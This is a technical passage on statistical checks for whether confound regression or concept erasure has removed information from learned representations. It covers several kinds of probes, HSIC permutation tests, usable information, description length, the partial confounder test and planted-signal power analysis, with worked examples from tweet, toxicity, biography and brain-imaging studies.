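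The probes should come from several families, because each can fail in a different way. A linear probe misses differences in spread and correlation. A small decision tree can miss a difference in correlation because it is built one cut at a time, and no single cut on either feature separates the scanners. A nearest-neighbour probe works poorly when many irrelevant features determine which cases are close together. A kernel probe's performance depends on the distance at which two cases count as similar, and a neural network may train badly.

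Simai and colleagues found such disagreements when they tested their autoencoder on two sets of tweets. These are the accuracies of new probes for the author's dialect:

| Probe | Tweets labelled for mentions | Tweets labelled for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with four layers | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.3% | 62.4% |
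| Guessing the larger group | 50.1% | 63.1% |

With the neural network alone, erasure on the first set would have looked almost complete, but nearest neighbours did seven points better than guessing. On the second set, nearest neighbours did worst.

A successful probe proves more than a failed one. Let ℓ be a probe's average log loss on new cases, measured in bits. Apart from sampling error, the information that the representation X contains about the confound C satisfies

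I(C; X) ≥ H(C) − ℓ,

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the confound before anyone sees the representation. For two equally large groups, H(C) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.9 bits proves that at least 0.1 bits remain. A probe at chance has a loss of 1 bit, which proves only that at least 0 bits remain. That is true of any representation, so the failure limits what this particular probe can recover and sets no limit on any other.

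Simai and colleagues give an example in which a different probe could do much better. Matching the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic prompts lowered new probes' accuracy to 71.3%, but the map that does this is invertible, so someone who knows it can undo it. When the researchers undid the map before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited states.

### Repeating the checks within groups

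The analyst should then repeat these steps among cases with the same task label, and among cases with the same value of other variables that a user of the data might know. In the XOR example, every check on the whole dataset fails to detect Z, although anyone who knows W can work out Z exactly.

The analyst can train a separate probe for each value of W or use a nonlinear probe that receives W. Giving W to a linear probe as an extra input isn't enough. The probe would use the same weights for the representation at both values of W, so it would still fail in the XOR example, where the relation reverses between those values.

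Small groups limit this step. He and colleagues calculated the AUC within a diagnosis only if the test data contained at least 20 patients with that diagnosis who had a chest tube and at least 20 who did not. With only 20 cases in one group, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.5 extends at least 0.13 in each direction, however large the other group is. They also recommend looking at each diagnosis separately, because an average across diagnoses can hide a leak in one of them.

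*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) shows how much the choice of check can matter in concept erasure. Pont and Garth tested seven existing erasers and their own preprocessing step, TCR-DIS, on four datasets. TCR-DIS reduces the overlap between the task and the concept before another method erases the concept. They measured leakage from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect prediction), and their main comparison included only edits with less than 10% linear leakage.

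They then measured leakage in two further ways. For within-class leakage, they trained a separate linear probe for each value of the task label. For nonlinear leakage, they trained neural networks with up to three hidden layers. The table shows results for online comments, where the task was to detect toxicity and the erased concept was whether a comment mentioned gender or sexual orientation:

| Edit | Linear | Linear, within class | Nonlinear |
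|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 51.9% | 42.8% |
| LEACE | Below 10% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| TCR-DIS, then LEACE | Below 10% | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| TCR-DIS, then INLP | Below 10% | 5.5% | 32.6% |
| Obliviator | Below 10% | 24.3% | 21.5% |
| KRaM | Below 10% | 22.9% | 11.4% |

All the edited versions passed the linear check. Adding TCR-DIS to LEACE removed more than two thirds of the within-class leakage but did not reduce the nonlinear leakage. Of the 15 edits in the full comparison, INLP after TCR-DIS had the least within-class leakage and KRaM had the least nonlinear leakage. KRaM also hurt task performance more than LEACE did, with toxicity accuracy of 62.2% compared with 67.6%.

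The columns are not directly comparable, so comparisons down a column are safer. Only the within-class probes gave both concept groups equal weight in training, which may be why even the unedited data leaked more within classes.

Results were more extreme for short biographies of surgeons and nurses. LEACE again reduced linear leakage of gender to less than 10%, but within-class leakage was 95.1% and nonlinear leakage was 98.1%, both within four percentage points of the values for unedited biographies.

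### Testing for any kind of dependence

HSIC, which some erasers minimize during training, can also serve as a test. It measures how much cases with similar representations also tend to have similar values of the confound. If the confound splits the cases into two equally large groups, and two cases count as similar in the confound only when they belong to the same group, HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD from the previous section.

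In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the calculation detects the difference in spread. With a similarity scale of σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.58 for two people on scanner A, 0.23 for two people on scanner B, and 0.30 for two people on different scanners. The squared MMD is 0.58 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.30, or about 0.2, and HSIC is about 0.025. Both measures would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

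An estimate from a finite sample is rarely exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how large it could be by chance. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Calculate HSIC from the representations and the true confound values.
2. Leave the representations in place, shuffle the confound values among the cases, and calculate HSIC again.
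3. Repeat the shuffling many times to find the range of values that chance produces.
4. Reject independence if the original HSIC is above the chosen cut-off, such as the 95th percentile of the shuffled values.

With a suitable kernel and enough data, this test will detect any fixed dependence, but it can miss one in a small sample. As the previous section reported, Simai and colleagues' test detected no dialect information in samples of 1,000 tweets but often detected some in samples of 5,000. With 2,000 tweets, it rejected independence in four of 20 samples from each dataset. A researcher who had only 1,000 tweets might have concluded that erasure was complete.

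The test also loses power as the number of features grows. Suppose two groups differ by one standard deviation in the mean of a single feature, and every other feature is random noise. With one feature, the squared distance between two cases averages 2 if they come from the same group and 3 if they come from different groups. With 100 features, the averages are 200 and 201, with a standard deviation of about 28. The group difference is unchanged, but it now has almost no effect on which cases are similar.

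Reddi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that added features while keeping the total information constant. They explain that some researchers had believed otherwise because the error in estimating the MMD does not grow with the number of features. But the true MMD, which the test has to distinguish from zero, shrinks as features are added.

*Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) proves that a related test based on distances can have no useful power in high dimensions when two sets of variables are uncorrelated but nonlinearly dependent. Confound regression leaves the features and the confound in this state, although the theorem concerns two random vectors and a confound is often a single variable. The paper proposes calculating the statistic for small parts of the data and adding up the results. But adding up a separate HSIC for each feature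 would miss a difference between the groups in how features correlate, because each feature alone has the same distribution in both groups.

The test's result also depends on the kernel's scale. A common choice is the median distance between cases, which gave the most power in one of Reddi and colleagues' simulations but not in another. *Kernel Two-Sample and Independence Tests for Non-Stationary Random Processes* (2020) instead chooses the scale using one part of the data and runs the test on the rest. If an eraser minimized HSIC during training, the analyst should also try scales that the eraser did not use.

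### What each check finds in the toy examples

The table applies the checks to the four earlier examples, assuming plenty of data and few features:

| Remainder | Group means | Variances and correlations | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved relation with age | Yes, with three age bands | Yes, with three age bands | Only if it predicts age bands | Only if it predicts age bands | Yes |
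| Difference in spread | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Difference in correlation | No | Yes | No | Yes, but a small tree may fail | Yes, if it uses both features together |
| XOR, all cases | No | No | No | No | No |
| XOR, separately for each value of W | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for linear probes assume that the analyst trains the probes fully with a convex loss and evaluates them by that loss. A linear classifier evaluated by accuracy can sometimes exploit a difference in spread, as an experiment described below shows.

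### Measuring how hard the confound is to extract

Information can be present but impractical to use. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In the usual mathematical sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone without the key can't use it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of predictors, V:

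I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X).

Here H_V(C) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family V can achieve without the representation, and H_V(C | X) is the lowest it can achieve with it. The difference is called V-information or usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

In the example of unequal spread, a linear probe has 0 bits of usable information about the scanner, while a probe that can also use x² has 0.27 bits. That is all the information there is, because the best possible rule depends only on x².

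Replacing x with x², as in an earlier example, would give a linear probe the same 0.27 bits without adding any information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that are easier to learn from than the raw data. It also describes a conditional version that measures what a representation adds when the predictor already has another variable. In the XOR example, the representation alone gives a suitable nonlinear family 0 bits of usable information about Z, but it gives 1 bit when the family also has W.

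Usable information measures how well the best predictor in a family performs, but not how much data it takes to find that predictor. Description length reflects both. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender knows the confound labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches. Before each new batch, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next message. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to that label. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

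For example, suppose there are 10,000 labels from two equally large groups, and a probe eventually predicts them with 90% accuracy from either of two representations. Each label takes 1 bit to encode while the probe is at chance and 0.47 bits once it reaches 90% accuracy. With the first representation, the probe goes from chance to 90% after 100 labels, so the total is 100 + 9,900 × 0.47, or about 4,750 bits. With the second, it needs 5,000 labels, and the total is 7,350 bits. The confound is much harder to learn from the second representation, even though the final accuracy is the same.

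Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced description length as a measure for probes and found it more informative and stable than accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another way to calculate it, which adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to its prediction error.

Both measures help to compare corrections that leave some information behind, but neither can show that a better probe would fail to recover the confound. When the description is long, someone with a few hundred labelled cases may be unable to recover the confound, while someone with a million may still succeed.

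### Testing whether a model's predictions depend on the confound

A researcher may care less about what a representation contains than about whether a particular model's predictions depend on the confound. A simple correlation between the predictions and the confound isn't enough to tell, because if patients are older than healthy people, even a model that detects only the disease will give older people higher scores on average.

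Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes the partial confounder test for this purpose. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the confound among people with the same outcome. For age and a diagnosis, the test works as follows:

1. Collect the finished model's predictions for people it was not trained on.
2. Estimate how age is distributed at each value of the diagnosis.
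3. Rearrange the ages among people many times, favouring arrangements that fit this estimate. With only two diagnoses, this is roughly the same as shuffling ages among the patients and, separately, among the healthy people.
4. Calculate R² between the predictions and the true ages, and between the predictions and each rearranged set of ages.
5. Take as the p-value the share of rearranged sets with an R² at least as high as the true one.

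The rearranged ages are still related to the diagnosis but have no other connection with the predictions. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the predictions depend on age beyond what the diagnosis explains. The test does not require retraining the model and also works for continuous outcomes, such as a symptom score.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the confound fully explains the relationship between the predictions and the outcome. A small p-value in this test is evidence against full confounding, whereas in the partial test it is evidence that the confound influences the predictions. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a UK Biobank study, used both tests to check whether confounds were driving its predictions, because brain scans contain so much information about age and sex.

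Spisak applied the partial test to models trained on brain-connectivity data from 1,865 people and found confounds that earlier work had not reported. The test also detected bias in several cases after standard corrections.

Spisak cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence can control false alarms for every possible distribution and still have useful power. The partial test therefore relies on a good estimate of how the confound depends on the outcome. Its R² statistic responds mainly to differences in average predictions, so it could miss predictions that differ between sites only in how variable they are. The test also applies to only one model, and a new model trained on the same representation might use the confound even if the old one did not.

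### Running the same analysis on the confound and on null data

Some false results come from the analysis rather than the brain data. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) recommend checking for this by running the same analysis on three other kinds of data: variables from the experiment's design, such as trial order; control measurements, such as reaction times; and simulated data with no effect.

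Their first example has four scanning runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. Suppose brain activity depends only on order and is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. Both conditions then average 15, and a t-test shows no difference between them.

A classifier tested by leaving out one run at a time gets every trial wrong. If the left-out run has A first, the remaining A trials are 10, 20 and 20, which average 16.7, and the remaining B trials average 13.3. The left-out A trial is 10, closer to the B average, and the left-out B trial is 20, closer to the A average, so the classifier mislabels both.

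If reaction times also depend only on order, a t-test on them will again show no difference. Running the same classifier on the reaction times, or on the trial numbers, reveals the problem by giving 0% accuracy. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, restores the accuracy to 50%.

The second example uses real recordings from 17 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand. The classifier appeared to detect which hand they used from activity across much of the brain within two seconds, before the blood flow that the scanner measures could have responded. When Görgen and colleagues ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% produced a significant effect instead of the intended 5%.

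The cause was a difference in variance. Each run had 12 left presses and three right presses, and the researchers averaged the responses for each hand before training a linear classifier. An average of three trials has four times the variance of an average of 12. The classifier puts its boundary between the two training averages. The more variable group's average tends to lie further from the true mean, so the boundary usually falls on the same side of that mean. New cases from the more variable group then land beyond the boundary more often than cases from the other group, which raises accuracy above 50%. Using equal numbers of trials reduced the false-positive rate to 5.4%.

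To apply this approach to confound regression, an analyst can replace the brain data with the confound and run the whole pipeline, including the correction. If the pipeline can still predict the outcome, the correction has failed in the simplest case. The analyst can also replace the brain data with random features. Above-chance predictions would then suggest that the correction adds information, as in the shuffling test described earlier. Görgen and colleagues stress that their approach can reveal problems but can't guarantee that there are none.

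### Planting a signal and reporting the result

When a check finds nothing, the reader needs to know how strong a signal it could have detected. Simai and colleagues ran their HSIC test on the unedited representations as a positive control, and it rejected independence in all 20 samples, even with 1,000 tweets. The unedited data contain a strong signal, so this control shows that the test worked but not whether it could detect a weak signal.

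A better positive control is a weak signal that the analyst deliberately adds. The analyst can first shuffle the confound labels in the corrected data, which breaks any remaining link with the representation. The analyst then adds a known difference between the shuffled groups, such as a 10% larger standard deviation in five features, and runs the full check. Repeating this with new shuffles and different signal strengths shows how strong the signal must be for the check to detect it 80% of the time. The analyst should test each kind of difference separately, because a check that detects small differences in means may miss much larger differences in correlation.

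Even a perfectly trained probe needs enough test cases to show that it is better than chance. The table gives the approximate true AUC that a probe must have for a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect it 80% of the time:

| Test cases in each group | Smallest detectable AUC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 |

These figures ignore the difficulty of training the probe, which the planted signal does include.

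Trying many probes creates the opposite problem, because the best of 15 useless probes will usually score slightly above chance. He et al. avoided this by selecting a probe on validation data and scoring only that probe on the test data. Simai et al. trained each neural-network probe three times and reported the highest accuracy, which is cautious when the aim is to show that little remains. An analyst who reports a maximum can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search to see how high the maximum would be by chance.

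A useful report gives the types of probe, the number of cases used to fit the correction and to train and test the probes, the confidence interval for probe performance, and the weakest planted signal that the check could detect. For example: "We fitted the correction on 3,000 people, trained five types of probe on another 3,000, and tested the best on 1,000 people from each scanner. Its AUC was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.495 to 0.545). The same procedure detected a planted 10% difference in the standard deviation of five features in 80% of repetitions."
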